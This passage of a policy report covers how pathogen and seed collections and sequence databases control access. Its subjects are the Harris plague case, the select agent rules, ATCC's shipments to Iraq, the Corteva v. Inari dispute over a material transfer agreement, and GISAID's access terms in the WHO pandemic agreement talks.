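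A few days after placing the order, Harris telephoned ATCC to ask where it was. The employee who took the call became suspicious and notified the authorities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Citizen Scientists Attract Attention of Authorities*. The bacteria still reached Harris, and federal agents arrived the next day. They found the vials in the glove compartment of his car. At his house, investigators found rifles, blasting caps and white separatist literature.

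Harris, who had belonged to the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, said he was researching a book on defense against biological warfare. Tests later showed the bacteria had lost much of their potency. According to *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, prosecutors were shaken to learn that no federal law restricted possession of plague bacteria.

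The case against Harris therefore rested on the lie he had told to get them. He first faced a charge of receiving stolen property, and federal prosecutors later brought four counts of mail and wire fraud. In April 1997 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, and the government dropped the rest. The judge gave him 18 months' probation and 200 hours of community service. According to The Cincinnati Enquirer, the court also barred him from claiming to work for the CIA and from obtaining or experimenting with germs, except at an approved laboratory where he had a verified job. The American Society for Microbiology expelled him, the only person it had ever expelled.

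Ten months after the sentence, the FBI arrested Harris again in Nevada, over what turned out to be a harmless anthrax strain used in animal vaccines. In *Statement of the Justice Department* (1998), the department announced that it was dropping the new charges but accusing him of violating his probation.

ATCC's screening failed when it sent a pathogen to Harris, a water tester using borrowed credentials, though an alert employee made up for the failure. Prosecutors did not need an MTA to charge him, because lying to a seller to obtain goods by mail can be fraud regardless of the contract.

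Some of ATCC's current steps would have made his plan harder. He would have needed a business address and signatures from a biosafety officer and someone with authority to bind the company. He could still have tried to invent or impersonate those people, and the account application alone wouldn't show how thoroughly ATCC checks for that.

### Registration becomes a legal duty

Congress responded to the Harris case with a section of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 that required the Department of Health and Human Services to regulate transfers of dangerous organisms. CDC's rule took effect on April 15, 1997, days before Harris was sentenced. Ostroff (1998), a senior CDC epidemiologist, explained to two Senate committees how the rule worked, in *1998 Congressional Hearings*.

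The rule listed about 40 viruses, bacteria, fungi and toxins as select agents. A laboratory that wanted to send or receive one had to register with CDC, certify that it met the required biosafety standard and obtain a site number. For each transfer, both sides filled in a form giving their registration numbers, the agent, the amount and the proposed use. An official at the receiving laboratory signed the request, and an official at the sending laboratory checked that the recipient's registration was valid and could ask CDC if it was unclear. The recipient had to acknowledge delivery within three working days, and CDC kept a copy of the form, which the FBI could consult.

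Harris would have struggled with this because he would have needed a registered laboratory and a second person to sign for the bacteria. The form also included a question about the planned use, which ATCC's account application doesn't.

By March 1998, CDC had mailed about 600 application packages, registered about 60 facilities, and received forms for about 130 shipments. *Congress considers greater federal oversight of labs handling select agents*, an article in the medical laboratory magazine MLO, explained that a laboratory had to register only if it shipped these agents, not if it merely kept them. Ostroff's account of the rule also included laboratories that received shipments. The low number of registrations therefore doesn't show that most laboratories were breaking the law, since a scientist who already had plague bacteria in the freezer could keep them there without registering.

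Congress closed this gap after someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and senators in 2001, killing five people. The USA PATRIOT Act of that year banned fugitives, felons and certain others from possessing select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then required laboratories to register before possessing, using or transferring a select agent.

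CDC and USDA now run the Federal Select Agent Program together. The FBI checks the people who will have access to the agents, and CDC or USDA must approve each transfer before shipment. ATCC is a registered supplier, subject to federal inspection. It can't send a select agent to an unregistered customer, even one with a valid MTA and a perfect record.

The program doesn't cover every dangerous organism, or even every strain of the organisms on its list. It excludes some weakened strains of plague bacteria, for example, so its rules might not apply to an order like Harris's, depending on how the strain had lost its potency.

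### The shipments to Iraq

Harris got his plague bacteria by lying about his position. Iraq's government obtained anthrax from ATCC in the 1980s without disguising what it was, a state with universities, hospitals and laboratories.

A 1994 report by the Senate Banking Committee, under its chairman Donald Riegle, listed organisms that ATCC sent to Iraqi state bodies between 1985 and 1989, including the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism. The US Department of Commerce had licensed the exports. Iraq was then at war with Iran, and the United States was improving its relations with Baghdad. The orders also had a plausible civilian purpose, because anthrax infects livestock in the region and veterinary laboratories need reference strains to diagnose it.

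Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had secretly produced anthrax and botulinum toxin for biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported that Iraq had settled on one strain for its anthrax weapons, number 14578 in ATCC's catalog. The Senate committee had found that strain in a shipment from May 1986.

ATCC had complied with the checks then in force. More paperwork about the buyer's identity would probably have made no difference, because the buyer was a government and could have produced any signatures and certificates required. The useful question was what Iraq wanted the bacteria for, and the Commerce Department, which could draw on US intelligence, was better able to answer it than a culture collection.

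An MTA limiting Iraq to research would have helped even less. In 1931 Iraq had joined the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, yet it was using chemical weapons against Iran while these orders went through. A government willing to break that treaty would hardly have worried about losing its ATCC account.

### What the agreement adds to the law

For select agents, it is hard to credit the MTA with much, since prison is a stronger deterrent than a closed account.

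The contract matters more for organisms that aren't on the federal list. For a harmless laboratory strain or a common cell line, it may be the only rule against giving a sample to another lab. Such a transfer would mostly lose ATCC a sale, though it would also make it less certain that scientists are working with the strain they think they have. *Salmonella* can make people seriously ill but isn't a select agent. For pathogens like this, the ban on onward transfer may provide some protection that the federal program doesn't.

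ATCC depends heavily on customers to report their own transfers. It can ask for an institution's internal records, and a paper that credits ATCC for a strain might reveal that the laboratory never bought it. Neither method would reliably detect an unreported transfer. To measure compliance, researchers could ask laboratories where they got their ATCC strains and compare the answers with ATCC's sales records and transfer notices.

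Outsiders can also easily miss sanctions, because the agreement doesn't require ATCC to announce that it has cut off a customer. Disputes become public when they reach a court, as with Corteva's suit against Inari over seed from the collection.

One of the publicly known criminal cases involved Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh, who bought two common species of bacteria for Steven Kurtz, an artist who wanted them for his work. Prosecutors charged both men with mail and wire fraud in 2004, according to The Scientist's *Geneticist sentenced in art case*. Ferrell eventually pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor of "mailing an injurious article" (Katsnelson, *Geneticist pleads guilty to misdemeanor in "art bioterror" case*). A judge dismissed the charges against Kurtz in 2008.

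## Corteva v. Inari: a transfer agreement tested in court

Seed companies often deposit seed with ATCC when they apply for patents. In September 2023 Corteva, one of the largest seed companies, sued Inari, a younger competitor that develops gene-edited crops, over seed that Inari had bought from ATCC. Patent law entitled the public to get this seed, but ATCC supplied it under an MTA that barred commercial use. A federal court in Delaware had to decide whether the contract could limit what Inari did with the seed.

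### Why the public can order patented seed

A US patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In exchange, the inventor has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. An engineer can usually do this with words and drawings, but a plant breeder may not be able to, because nobody can make a seed from a written description.

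Inventors with this problem began to deposit samples in public collections and cite the deposits in their applications. The Patent Office objected at first, but an appeals court approved the practice in 1970, according to *Memorandum* (2024), an opinion by John Murphy, the judge in Corteva's case. The public has to be able to get samples once the patent is granted.

Depositing a sample is optional. Whether a patent needed a deposit usually comes up only if someone later challenges its description as inadequate and the owner relies on the sample to defend it.

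One of the patents in the case covers an insect-resistant corn event known as DP-004114-3. Seed companies use "event" to mean the insertion of a particular gene at a particular place in a plant's chromosomes. The applicants deposited at least 2,500 seeds with ATCC in November 2010 and promised to make samples available to the public. In the same passage of the patent, they reserved their patent rights and prohibited unauthorized multiplication of the seed.

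Farmers buy hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing two inbred lines. Seed companies don't sell the inbred lines, and Corteva's customers have to accept a license that forbids breeding or research with the seed they buy. But Corteva had deposited inbred lines with ATCC, where a competitor with an account could order them.

Corteva also held plant variety protection certificates, which are patent-like rights in new varieties, on much of this seed. Applicants for a certificate have to deposit seed too, but it goes to a federal laboratory in Fort Collins, Colorado, which doesn't release it until the certificate expires. A variety could be on sale at another collection while the laboratory was still withholding it.

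### From Virginia to Belgium

Inari denied wrongdoing but didn't dispute that it had bought the seed and worked on it abroad. Most of the details come from Corteva's complaint.

In 2019 Inari's Belgian company signed ATCC's material transfer agreement. The agreement allowed research in the laboratory of a named investigator and prohibited commercial use without ATCC's written consent. Commercial use included essentially any use or transfer for financial gain. A later version, which Corteva says Inari signed in 2022, had similar restrictions.

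The purchases began in May 2020. The Belgian company ordered through ATCC's European distributor but had the seed delivered to a consulting firm in Arlington, Massachusetts. The firm arranged the plant-health checks required for export and shipped the seed to Belgium. One order covered 12 kinds of seed. In total, Inari acquired Corteva's seed from ATCC more than 200 times, according to Murphy's *Memorandum* of August 21, 2026.

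Corteva alleged that Inari sequenced the seed in Belgium, grew more of it there and edited its genes to develop competing products. Corteva's US patents generally didn't cover work done in Belgium, but Inari still wanted to protect its own products in the American market. In a press release issued the day it sued (reproduced in Murphy's *Memorandum* of August 10, 2026), Corteva accused Inari of making "slight genetic modifications" to Corteva's traits and seeking US patents on them.

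Corteva learned of Inari's work in 2021, when Inari approached it. The two companies had no business relationship before then. Inari told Corteva that it had already done development work on two of Corteva's events, including a modified DP-004114-3, and was planning a product launch. It offered not to sell corn containing the events without a license if Corteva would work with it on Inari's soybeans.

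Corteva declined and asked where the seed had come from. Over many months it used Inari's answers, Inari's public statements and information from ATCC to piece together the purchases and exports. Inari's *Setting the Record Straight on the Corteva Litigation* (2026) calls these conversations voluntary disclosure, and says Inari told Corteva about the purchases and the foreign research between September 2021 and December 2022.

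Corteva might have learned of the purchases sooner, because the Patent Office's rules let a depositor arrange with the collection to receive the name and address of everyone who gets a sample. Either Corteva had no such arrangement for this seed or the notices didn't prompt it to investigate. According to the complaint, the first warning came from a company that wanted a deal, a year after the first purchase.

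### Four kinds of claim

Corteva sued under several bodies of law because each covered a different part of what Inari had done.

| Claim | Corteva's theory | Inari's main answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant variety rights | Shipping and exporting a protected variety infringes the certificate | Depositing the seed for a patent waived any objection to buying and moving it |
| Patent infringement | Inari's agent used the seed in Massachusetts, and Inari exported part of a patented plant | Plant-health testing isn't use, and a seed isn't a component of a plant |
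| Breach of contract | Inari transferred the seed and used it commercially | Federal deposit rules override those restrictions |
| Conversion (wrongful use of another's property) | Corteva still had an interest in the physical seed, which Inari treated as its own | Inari obtained the seed lawfully from a public source |

Corteva needed inventive arguments for patent infringement because most of Inari's work took place in Belgium, and buying a patented seed and sending it abroad is rarely infringement by itself. Corteva argued that the plant-health checks counted as using the invention in the United States. It also relied on a law against exporting a specially made component for assembly abroad, arguing that a seed "combines" with water, nutrients and light to make a plant. Third, it argued that ATCC had infringed by selling seed for a use that Corteva hadn't authorized, and that Inari had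 induced ATCC to do so.

Corteva also brought a claim under a Massachusetts law against unfair business practices, based partly on Inari's offer to hold back its corn in exchange for a soybean deal.

In August 2024, Murphy refused to dismiss any of the claims. At that stage he had to assume Corteva's factual allegations were true and decide only whether they could amount to a legal wrong. Corteva later added more patents to the case.

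### Suing on someone else's contract

The MTAs were between ATCC and Inari, and ATCC didn't sue. Corteva hadn't signed the 2019 agreement or its successors, and under the doctrine of privity, someone who isn't a party to a contract ordinarily can't enforce it.

Corteva relied on an exception for third-party beneficiaries, non-parties whom a contract is meant to benefit. Corteva proposed a three-part test, which Inari accepted. Corteva had to show that other parties had a valid contract, that they intended it to benefit Corteva, and that the benefit was immediate enough to imply that they accepted a duty to compensate Corteva for losing it.

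The wording of the MTAs supported Corteva's claim. They define a "Contributor" as anyone who deposits material and set out the contributor's rights. Under the 2019 agreement, for example, ATCC or its contributors keep ownership of the material. Murphy found the factual basis for Corteva's claim "compelling", and Inari didn't dispute it.

Inari argued instead that Corteva had given up any such benefit when it deposited the seed for public use, and that a jury should decide whether a patent depositor could be a contributor. Murphy thought both points depended on Inari's larger argument that the deposit rules overrode the MTA. If they did, Corteva would lose no matter who was entitled to enforce it, and if they didn't, Inari's two objections had no other support.

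This is useful to other depositors, but the ruling is a fairly weak precedent on the point because Inari barely contested it. The parties also hadn't settled which state's law applied. One MTA specified New York law and the others didn't specify any, so Murphy accepted what he called "the hodgepodge of authorities" the parties had cited.

### Inari's argument from the deposit rule

Inari's best argument was that ATCC couldn't restrict the seed in this way once the patents had issued. Inari relied on Rule 1.808 of the Patent Office's regulations, which requires a depositor to make the deposit on terms that ensure that "all restrictions imposed by the depositor on the availability to the public" end irrevocably when the office grants the patent.

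The rule then lists what a depositor may still require while the patent lasts. The depositor may require requests to be in writing and dated, with the requester's name and address and the deposit number. The depositor may also ask the collection to report who received a sample, but the list doesn't include a ban on commercial use.

The 2019 MTA gave Inari some support because it provided that federal law would prevail if the two conflicted over a patent deposit. Corteva had also acknowledged in its deposit paperwork that it had no right to stop ATCC from supplying people who were legally entitled to samples. Inari asked what would happen if a customer refused to sign the MTA. If ATCC turned that customer away, a condition on use would become a condition on access, which the rule forbids.

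Corteva answered that availability means being able to get the seed. Someone who buys a copy of a published patent can study it without gaining permission to manufacture the invention, and Corteva argued that the same should be true of someone who buys a deposited sample.

The US Department of Justice (DOJ) filed a statement in the case on May 11, 2026. Its Antitrust Division was worried about competition in the seed industry, which a few companies dominate. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026) compared examining a deposited sample to reading the written part of a patent. It urged the court to reject any infringement claim based on getting and using a deposit simply to "read" the invention. If a new company can't find out what a patent covers, it can't tell what it is free to make, and it can't build on the invention later.

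DOJ took no position on anything beyond reading, or on what Inari had done. It noted that it couldn't see most of the filings because they were sealed. At a hearing on May 29, its lawyer repeated that DOJ had no view on whether the exports, gene editing or commercial work were lawful, according to MLex (2026), a legal news service. Inari welcomed DOJ's statement but needed the court to go much further.

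### The ruling of August 21, 2026

Both companies asked Murphy to decide parts of the case before trial. Corteva sought summary judgment on its contract claims. A judge can grant summary judgment only if there is no reasonable dispute over the relevant facts.

Murphy began with principles that both companies and DOJ had accepted at the hearing. If a patent depends on a deposited sample for an adequate description, the public must be able to learn from the sample whatever the description requires. He called the things people do for this purpose "reading activities" and said they were privileged, so neither a patent nor a contract could make someone liable for them. Everything else remained subject to ordinary patent and contract law.

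A competitor that wants to check where the inserted gene sits in DP-004114-3 could sequence DNA from the deposited seed, which seems comparable to reading the patent. Growing a few plants might be comparable too, if some other invention could be understood only that way. Editing the event and preparing the result for sale is much harder to describe as learning what Corteva had disclosed.

On this basis, Murphy rejected the argument that Rule 1.808 invalidated the MTA's restrictions. The rule covers availability, he wrote, and "says not a word about commercial use or transfer". He called Inari's focus on access a "critical misdirection". He accepted that federal law would prevail over the MTA in a conflict but found no conflict. He also rejected Inari's arguments from the Budapest Treaty, the international agreement on patent deposits, and from Corteva's deposit paperwork, because both concerned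 the right to obtain samples, which Corteva didn't contest.

Inari also objected that the MTA could restrict the seed after the patent had expired. The Supreme Court has held that a patent owner can't collect royalties for using an invention after its patent ends, and Inari compared the MTA to a license that charges such royalties. Murphy didn't think the royalty rule applied to a limit on using a biological sample. He also thought the objection was speculative, because nobody had shown how ATCC would answer a request for commercial use of a deposit whose patent had expired.

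The ruling is persuasive on the wording of the rule, but Murphy did not decide one part of Inari's argument, whether ATCC may refuse a customer who wants only to read a sample and won't sign the MTA. Corteva's position also contains some tension. Rule 1.808 limits restrictions "imposed by the depositor", so the MTA is easier to reconcile with the rule if the restrictions belong to ATCC. Yet Corteva could sue only by showing that the contract was meant to protect depositors like itself.

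Despite agreeing with Corteva on the law, Murphy denied it summary judgment on both contract counts, one against each Inari company. He gave two reasons:

- The companies disagreed about what exactly Inari had done with the seed and how the MTAs' wording applied to it. Deciding whether particular acts breach a contract is normally a job for a jury, and so is deciding whether they amounted to reading.
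- The jury was going to hear about the same conduct anyway, for the patent and damages claims. Taking the contract claims away from it would save little and might cause confusion.

Inari suggested that Murphy could grant summary judgment to Inari instead. He declined, calling the suggestion "rather unfair and opportunistic", since Inari hadn't filed its own motion on those counts.

In its counterclaims, Inari challenged the validity of five of Corteva's patents and more than 230 of its plant variety certificates, and accused Corteva of using the lawsuit to crush a competitor. On August 10, Murphy dismissed Inari's claims of false advertising and abuse of process, which concerned the press release and Corteva's publicity about the case. The August 21 ruling removed some of Inari's validity challenges. Murphy also narrowed Corteva's claims but refused to find before trial that Inari had not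 infringed the patents, according to MLex's *Inari must face trimmed US patent claims from Corteva, judge rules*.

### Three days of trial

The jury trial was set for September 23, 2026. According to Law360's *Seed Patent Fight Settles 3 Days Into Trial*, it concerned three patents and the alleged misappropriation of seed samples, and the companies settled three days in, before a verdict.

Most of the settlement is confidential. Martin (2026), in *Seed Innovation Case Ends with Settlement*, reported these terms:

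- Inari will destroy the material it obtained from seed depositories that was linked to Corteva, along with related material that it developed from those deposits.
- Inari will transfer intellectual property associated with its edited versions of Corteva's events.
- The companies will negotiate certain licenses.

The companies haven't disclosed whether Inari paid anything. The public terms favor Corteva, which gets rid of the edited seed and acquires rights in the edits. The licensing talks may be Inari's best hope of recovering something from its work, but nobody outside the companies knows what the talks will cover.

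Corteva also had reason to avoid a verdict. Inari was still contesting valuable patents, and it estimated that Corteva's Qrome corn and Enlist soybeans together earned about $1 billion in royalties in 2025. An unfavorable verdict on those patents could have cost Corteva far more than it might have won over the seed samples.

We can't tell how much the MTA contributed to Corteva's settlement, because Inari also faced patent claims at the same trial. The MTA alone would have been a weak basis for some of these terms, since ATCC's current agreement contains little about destroying samples and lets customers own much of what they modify.

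Inari had years to grow the seed, and a packet overlooked in a freezer could restart the line. The announced terms don't include inspections, though the confidential ones may.

### A contract that follows the seed abroad

Monsanto could rely on its patent against Bowman because he grew the patented soybeans in Indiana. Inari grew its seed in Belgium, where the patent on DP-004114-3 had no force. The MTA still applied there because Inari's Belgian company had signed it, and the company's promise not to use the seed commercially applied wherever it planted the seed. The MTA also covered progeny, so it still bound Inari after Inari grew a new generation.

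But because of privity, the MTA still bound only the parties to it. If Inari had sold edited seed to a Belgian breeder, Corteva would have needed European patents or plant variety rights to stop the breeder from growing more. Inari says it has sold no products containing the disputed technology, so Corteva brought its case while the seed was still with a company it could sue under the MTA.

Inari revealed itself because it wanted to sell seed, a motive that someone misusing a pathogen wouldn't have. Corteva also had billions of dollars invested in its crops, which made three years in court worthwhile.

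The dispute was over who could profit from the seed, and nobody claimed that the seed was dangerous. Murphy's distinction between reading and other uses follows from the purpose of patents and would be a poor guide to safety. Growing a dangerous bacterium to understand a patent could count as reading, while selling a harmless product made from it could be a breach.

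## GISAID's terms for virus sequence data

In December 2006, Indonesia stopped sending influenza viruses to the World Health Organization (WHO). H5N1, a deadly bird flu, had hit Indonesia harder than any other country, and WHO's laboratories wanted the viruses because H5N1 might cause the next pandemic. According to Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals*, Indonesia objected that WHO's network had no rules to ensure fair access to the vaccines companies developed from its samples. Researchers in other developing countries had similar complaints. Scientific American's *Open-Access Flu Research Web Site Is Relaunched Amid Controversy* reported that drug companies were patenting vaccines made from donated viruses and selling them at prices many donors couldn't afford.

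Scientists had their own reasons for withholding sequences. If they put a genome online before publishing a paper on it, a faster group could analyze it and publish first. In 2006 Ilaria Capua, an Italian veterinary researcher, revealed that WHO also kept some bird flu data in a private database in Los Alamos, New Mexico, that only 15 laboratories could use.

GISAID began that year as an attempt to solve both problems, and opened its influenza database, EpiFlu, in May 2008. Contributors would release sequences immediately and keep whatever rights they had in them. In return, users would register and accept duties toward the laboratories behind the data. Indonesia agreed to share its H5N1 sequences through GISAID the same month. According to GISAID (2017), people hailed this as a diplomatic breakthrough. But sequences were only part of what WHO had lost, since its laboratories also needed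 live viruses.

### GISAID and GenBank

Scientists could already deposit sequences in GenBank, a public archive run by the US government. GenBank exchanges data with partner archives in Europe and Japan.

| | GenBank | GISAID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can download | Anyone, without logging in | Registered users who have identified themselves |
| Duties to the contributor | None imposed by the archive | Credit and efforts to collaborate |
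| Passing data on | Unrestricted | Only to other registered users |
| Release of new data | The contributor can wait until a paper comes out | As soon as GISAID's curators have processed the record |

GISAID argues that contributors to public archives lose their rights or leave them unprotected. "Lose" is too strong, because GenBank acknowledges in its policy that some contributors may claim patents or copyright in their data. But a contributor who has such a right will struggle to use it without knowing who downloaded the sequence. Across all kinds of organisms, the three public archives record 34 million downloads a year, and only 16 percent of their sequences include a country of origin, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026).

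GISAID calls its database "open access", which is true in that it is free and accepts users from anywhere. Advocates of open data usually take "open" to also mean that people can republish what they download, which GISAID forbids.

### What users agree to

The published access agreement took effect on March 16, 2011. It is a contract between the user and Freunde von GISAID, a German association.

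Suppose a clinic in Laos takes a swab from a patient and sends it to a laboratory in Australia, which sequences the virus and uploads the result. Under GISAID's agreement, the clinic is the originating laboratory and the Australian one is the submitting laboratory. A researcher in Boston who downloads the sequence takes on these duties:

- She must credit the clinic in any published results, and the Australian laboratory too.
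- She must make "best efforts" to collaborate with the clinic and involve it in her analysis. She has no such duty toward the Australian laboratory.
- She may share the data only with other registered users, unless the law requires otherwise.
- She may not use the data in connection with any other database of influenza sequences, or let others reach it through a separate portal, unless GISAID has authorized her to operate one.
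- She may not attach restrictions of her own to the data. GISAID's registration page gives the example of including any part of a sequence in a patent application.

According to the registration page, the ban on sharing extends to printing a sequence in a journal article and putting the data on a server that unregistered people can reach. Authors instead cite the record's accession number, and a reader who wants to check the analysis has to register.

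The duty to collaborate is the hardest to apply. The agreement doesn't define best efforts, and the registration page softens the duty by asking users to collaborate where appropriate. The researcher in Boston could easily email one clinic in Laos, but if she were comparing a million genomes from thousands of laboratories, she couldn't usefully involve them all. Credit is easier to give at that scale because GISAID can assign a single identifier to a whole collection of records, according to its *FAIR Principles*.

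The agreement requires no payment and reserves no vaccines for the country that supplied a virus. Contributors acknowledge that users intend to develop vaccines, tests and treatments from the data. A company could therefore use the Laotian sequence to design a profitable vaccine and owe the clinic only credit and an effort to collaborate.

Contributors also give up some control. They grant GISAID and its users an irrevocable license, so they can't withdraw it after a dispute. They can't stop a rival from registering, either.

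A user, by contrast, can lose access without notice, and any breach automatically ends their license. The user must then stop using all the data except what they contributed. Read literally, the terms would end the license even over a forgotten acknowledgment that nobody noticed.

Under the agreement, disputes involving a user go to arbitration in Germany under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. The arbitrators must apply German law and the agreement, but "otherwise" decide by what is fair, without regard to any country's law. Disputes involving a contributor fall under the law of the contributor's country. If the Laotian clinic accused the researcher in Boston of leaving its name off a paper, both provisions would seem to apply, and the agreement has no rule for reconciling them. It also isn't clear that the clinic could bring the claim itself. To do so, it might have to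 argue, as Corteva did over ATCC's contract, that the parties meant the agreement to benefit contributors.

### Does an influenza agreement cover the coronavirus?

The agreement defines data as material "pertaining to influenza viruses" and never mentions coronaviruses. GISAID opened EpiCoV, a separate database for the virus that causes COVID-19, in January 2020, almost nine years after the agreement took effect.

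GISAID nevertheless treats the same agreement as covering both. Its registration page applies the terms to "a GISAID Database" in general. In December 2025, GISAID wrote to the operator of a coronavirus dashboard, who had signed a supplementary agreement in May 2021. It told her that she had explicitly recognized that the access agreement fully governed her data (GISAID, *Individual Three redacted correspondence*, 2026).

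GISAID's position is strongest against users with a supplementary agreement like hers. An ordinary user could argue from the definition that the published text contains no promise about coronavirus data. GISAID could answer that it may change the terms by posting a notice on its website, and that anyone who keeps using the data accepts the change. An arbitrator would probably side with GISAID, since someone who registers to download coronavirus genomes can hardly believe that the terms concern only flu. But GISAID could remove the doubt by updating the definition.

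### How much the terms achieved

By January 31, 2026, GISAID held 17.6 million coronavirus entries from 222 countries and territories. The average nation shared 90 percent of its coronavirus sequences only through GISAID, according to the organization's *The average Nation shares 90% of its SARS-CoV-2 genetic sequence data* (2026).

The second figure, 90 percent, appears to count every territory equally, so Jersey, with one sequence, would have the same weight as the United States, with 5.4 million. The United States and the United Kingdom together supplied about 8.9 million entries, just over half of the total. In the extreme case where those two countries also put all their sequences in public archives and every other territory used only GISAID, the average territory would share 99 percent of its data exclusively through GISAID, but only 49 percent of all sequences would be exclusive to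 it. The 90 percent figure is therefore much better evidence of how laboratories in many countries share data than of where most of the data is.

It also doesn't show why those laboratories chose GISAID. Some may have insisted on credit and retained rights. Others may have used it because they already sent their flu sequences there, because its curators checked their records, or because most coronavirus data was there. A busy laboratory with no objection to GenBank might still have skipped it to avoid the work of depositing the same genome twice.

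The influenza cases are better evidence that the terms mattered. Indonesia had a public grievance about sharing viruses, then agreed to use a database designed to address part of it. In 2013 China immediately released sequences from the first human cases of H7N9, another bird flu, through GISAID. Stefan Elbe and Gemma Buckland-Merrett of the University of Sussex interviewed more than 20 people involved in sharing flu data and concluded that GISAID had built trust with several countries important to pandemic preparedness. Their study, which GISAID included in its 2017 submission to a UN biodiversity body, is the most direct evidence on motives, though interviews can't measure how much those countries would have shared otherwise.

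Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists shared virus genomes both with and without terms like GISAID's. GISAID dates the first coronavirus genomes on its platform to January 10, 2020. At about the same time, Zhang Yongzhen's group in Shanghai released one through an open online forum and GenBank. Researchers could usefully ask laboratories that deposited only with GISAID what they would have done if GenBank had been the only choice.

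The terms have little to do with preventing misuse of a dangerous virus. GISAID says registration upholds the integrity of its user community and lets it enforce the sharing rules. Users have to identify themselves, but they don't have to show that they can handle pathogens safely. They must obey the law in general, but no clause restricts making a virus from its sequence or trying to make it more transmissible. GISAID also wants as many legitimate users as possible, whereas a biosecurity check would start by identifying who shouldn't have the data.

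### The Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics cuts off GISAID

In February 2008, GISAID signed a contract with the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics (SIB), which would develop and maintain GISAID's first database, EpiFlu, while GISAID promoted it. According to Midpage's *Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics v. Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data* (2014), GISAID paid SIB only 500 Swiss francs and otherwise defaulted.

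SIB ended the contract in June 2009. On July 27, during the H1N1 flu pandemic, it disconnected the database from GISAID's website and redirected registered users to its own site. SIB's director, Ron Appel, argued that the default gave SIB the rights to the database under Swiss law. A GISAID board member replied that CDC and the Swiss government had already paid SIB for its work, Scientific American reported.

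GISAID launched a replacement in mid-September, built with the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and a German software company. It included the contents of the original database, which SIB was still running, so there were now two versions of EpiFlu. The disruption seems to have been short. WHO's flu centers used the new database that month to choose strains for the Southern Hemisphere's 2010 vaccine, according to CIDRAP News' *German government to host flu database* (2009). In October, the German agriculture ministry agreed to host the database permanently from 2011.

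The legal dispute took much longer. GISAID began arbitration in Geneva, as the contract provided, but the arbitrator ordered it to pay SIB. SIB then went to a federal court in Washington, D.C., because the GISAID body that had signed the contract was a nonprofit there. The New York Convention, an international treaty, requires courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions.

GISAID didn't appear in court, and on June 23, 2014, the judge entered a default judgment against it for $999,450.32, plus interest and $26,784.69 in legal fees and costs. The judgment doesn't show whether SIB received the money.

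SIB ran the servers for GISAID's website, so it could cut the site off in a day, but it took almost five years to get a US judgment for the money. Laboratories that had uploaded sequences were not parties to the contract between GISAID and SIB, yet their data ended up in two competing databases. The laboratories were protected only as long as both operators respected the access terms.

### From flu viruses to the WHO Pandemic Agreement

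WHO's members dealt separately with Indonesia's demand for vaccines. In 2011 they adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Vaccine makers that receive the viruses sign an MTA with WHO and promise benefits in return, such as a share of their vaccines during a pandemic.

These contracts apply to physical viruses. A company that can work from a sequence may not need the virus, at least at first. In 2009 two US companies, Novavax and AlphaVax, were already using EpiFlu data to develop prototype vaccines without waiting weeks for the CDC to release a reference strain.

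de Lima Campos and Sylvester, in *Open access or open extraction?*, an opinion article promoted by the AIDS Healthcare Foundation, argue that the framework secured virus samples but failed to deliver benefits reliably. Its vaccine promises haven't faced a full test, however, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011.

WHO's members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. In a pandemic, manufacturers would donate at least 10 percent of their vaccines, drugs and tests and reserve another 10 percent for WHO at cost, according to Cullinan (2026) in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*. Countries can't ratify the agreement until they settle an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, known as PABS. Much of the disagreement is about who should be able to download a sequence and on what terms.

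The Africa Group has proposed a "federated model". Countries, or hosts they choose, would keep the samples and raw sequence data. Researchers, health agencies and manufacturers would register with a WHO system and receive a single credential. Manufacturers would also have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. The European Union prefers a "hybrid model" that would keep existing databases, including open ones, and offer several routes to the data.

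Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported that developed countries wanted anonymous access to sequences. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, described a narrower gap after the July 2026 round. Under both models, users would accept binding terms, perhaps by clicking on an electronic agreement, but the two sides still disagreed about registration. Registration matters because WHO would have trouble enforcing a contract with someone who clicked "accept" without giving a name.

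### Registration against anonymous access

De Lima Campos and Sylvester argue that benefit sharing can't work without registration. If a company downloads a sequence anonymously, nobody can later connect the download to a vaccine. They point out that many scientific databases already require users to log in and accept terms, and that computers can authenticate themselves automatically when they exchange data.

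Opponents worry that combining data from many sources would become harder. In KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), Amber Scholz of Germany's Leibniz Institute said that studying how a new virus enters human cells requires data on both the virus and human proteins, and warned that separating some of this data would create "a huge amount of friction". The EU and other industrialized countries also fear that contracts at the earliest stage of research would burden small companies and cause scientists to avoid the system.

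Logging in is a small burden, and the millions of coronavirus sequences in GISAID suggest that science can proceed with it. The ban on sharing data with non-users is a larger burden, because a researcher who combines GISAID sequences with other data can't freely publish the combined file. Negotiators could require a login without banning sharing, but registered users could then give the data to people who hadn't accepted any terms.

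James Love, who directs the nonprofit Knowledge Ecology International, thinks a condition on access gives countries little leverage, because a company can often get the same pathogen or sequence elsewhere. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he proposes imposing the duties when a company seeks permission to sell a product. Governments then wouldn't have to prove which sequence it had used. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, an advocacy group, replied that a company that had signed nothing at the start could refuse a contract five years later.

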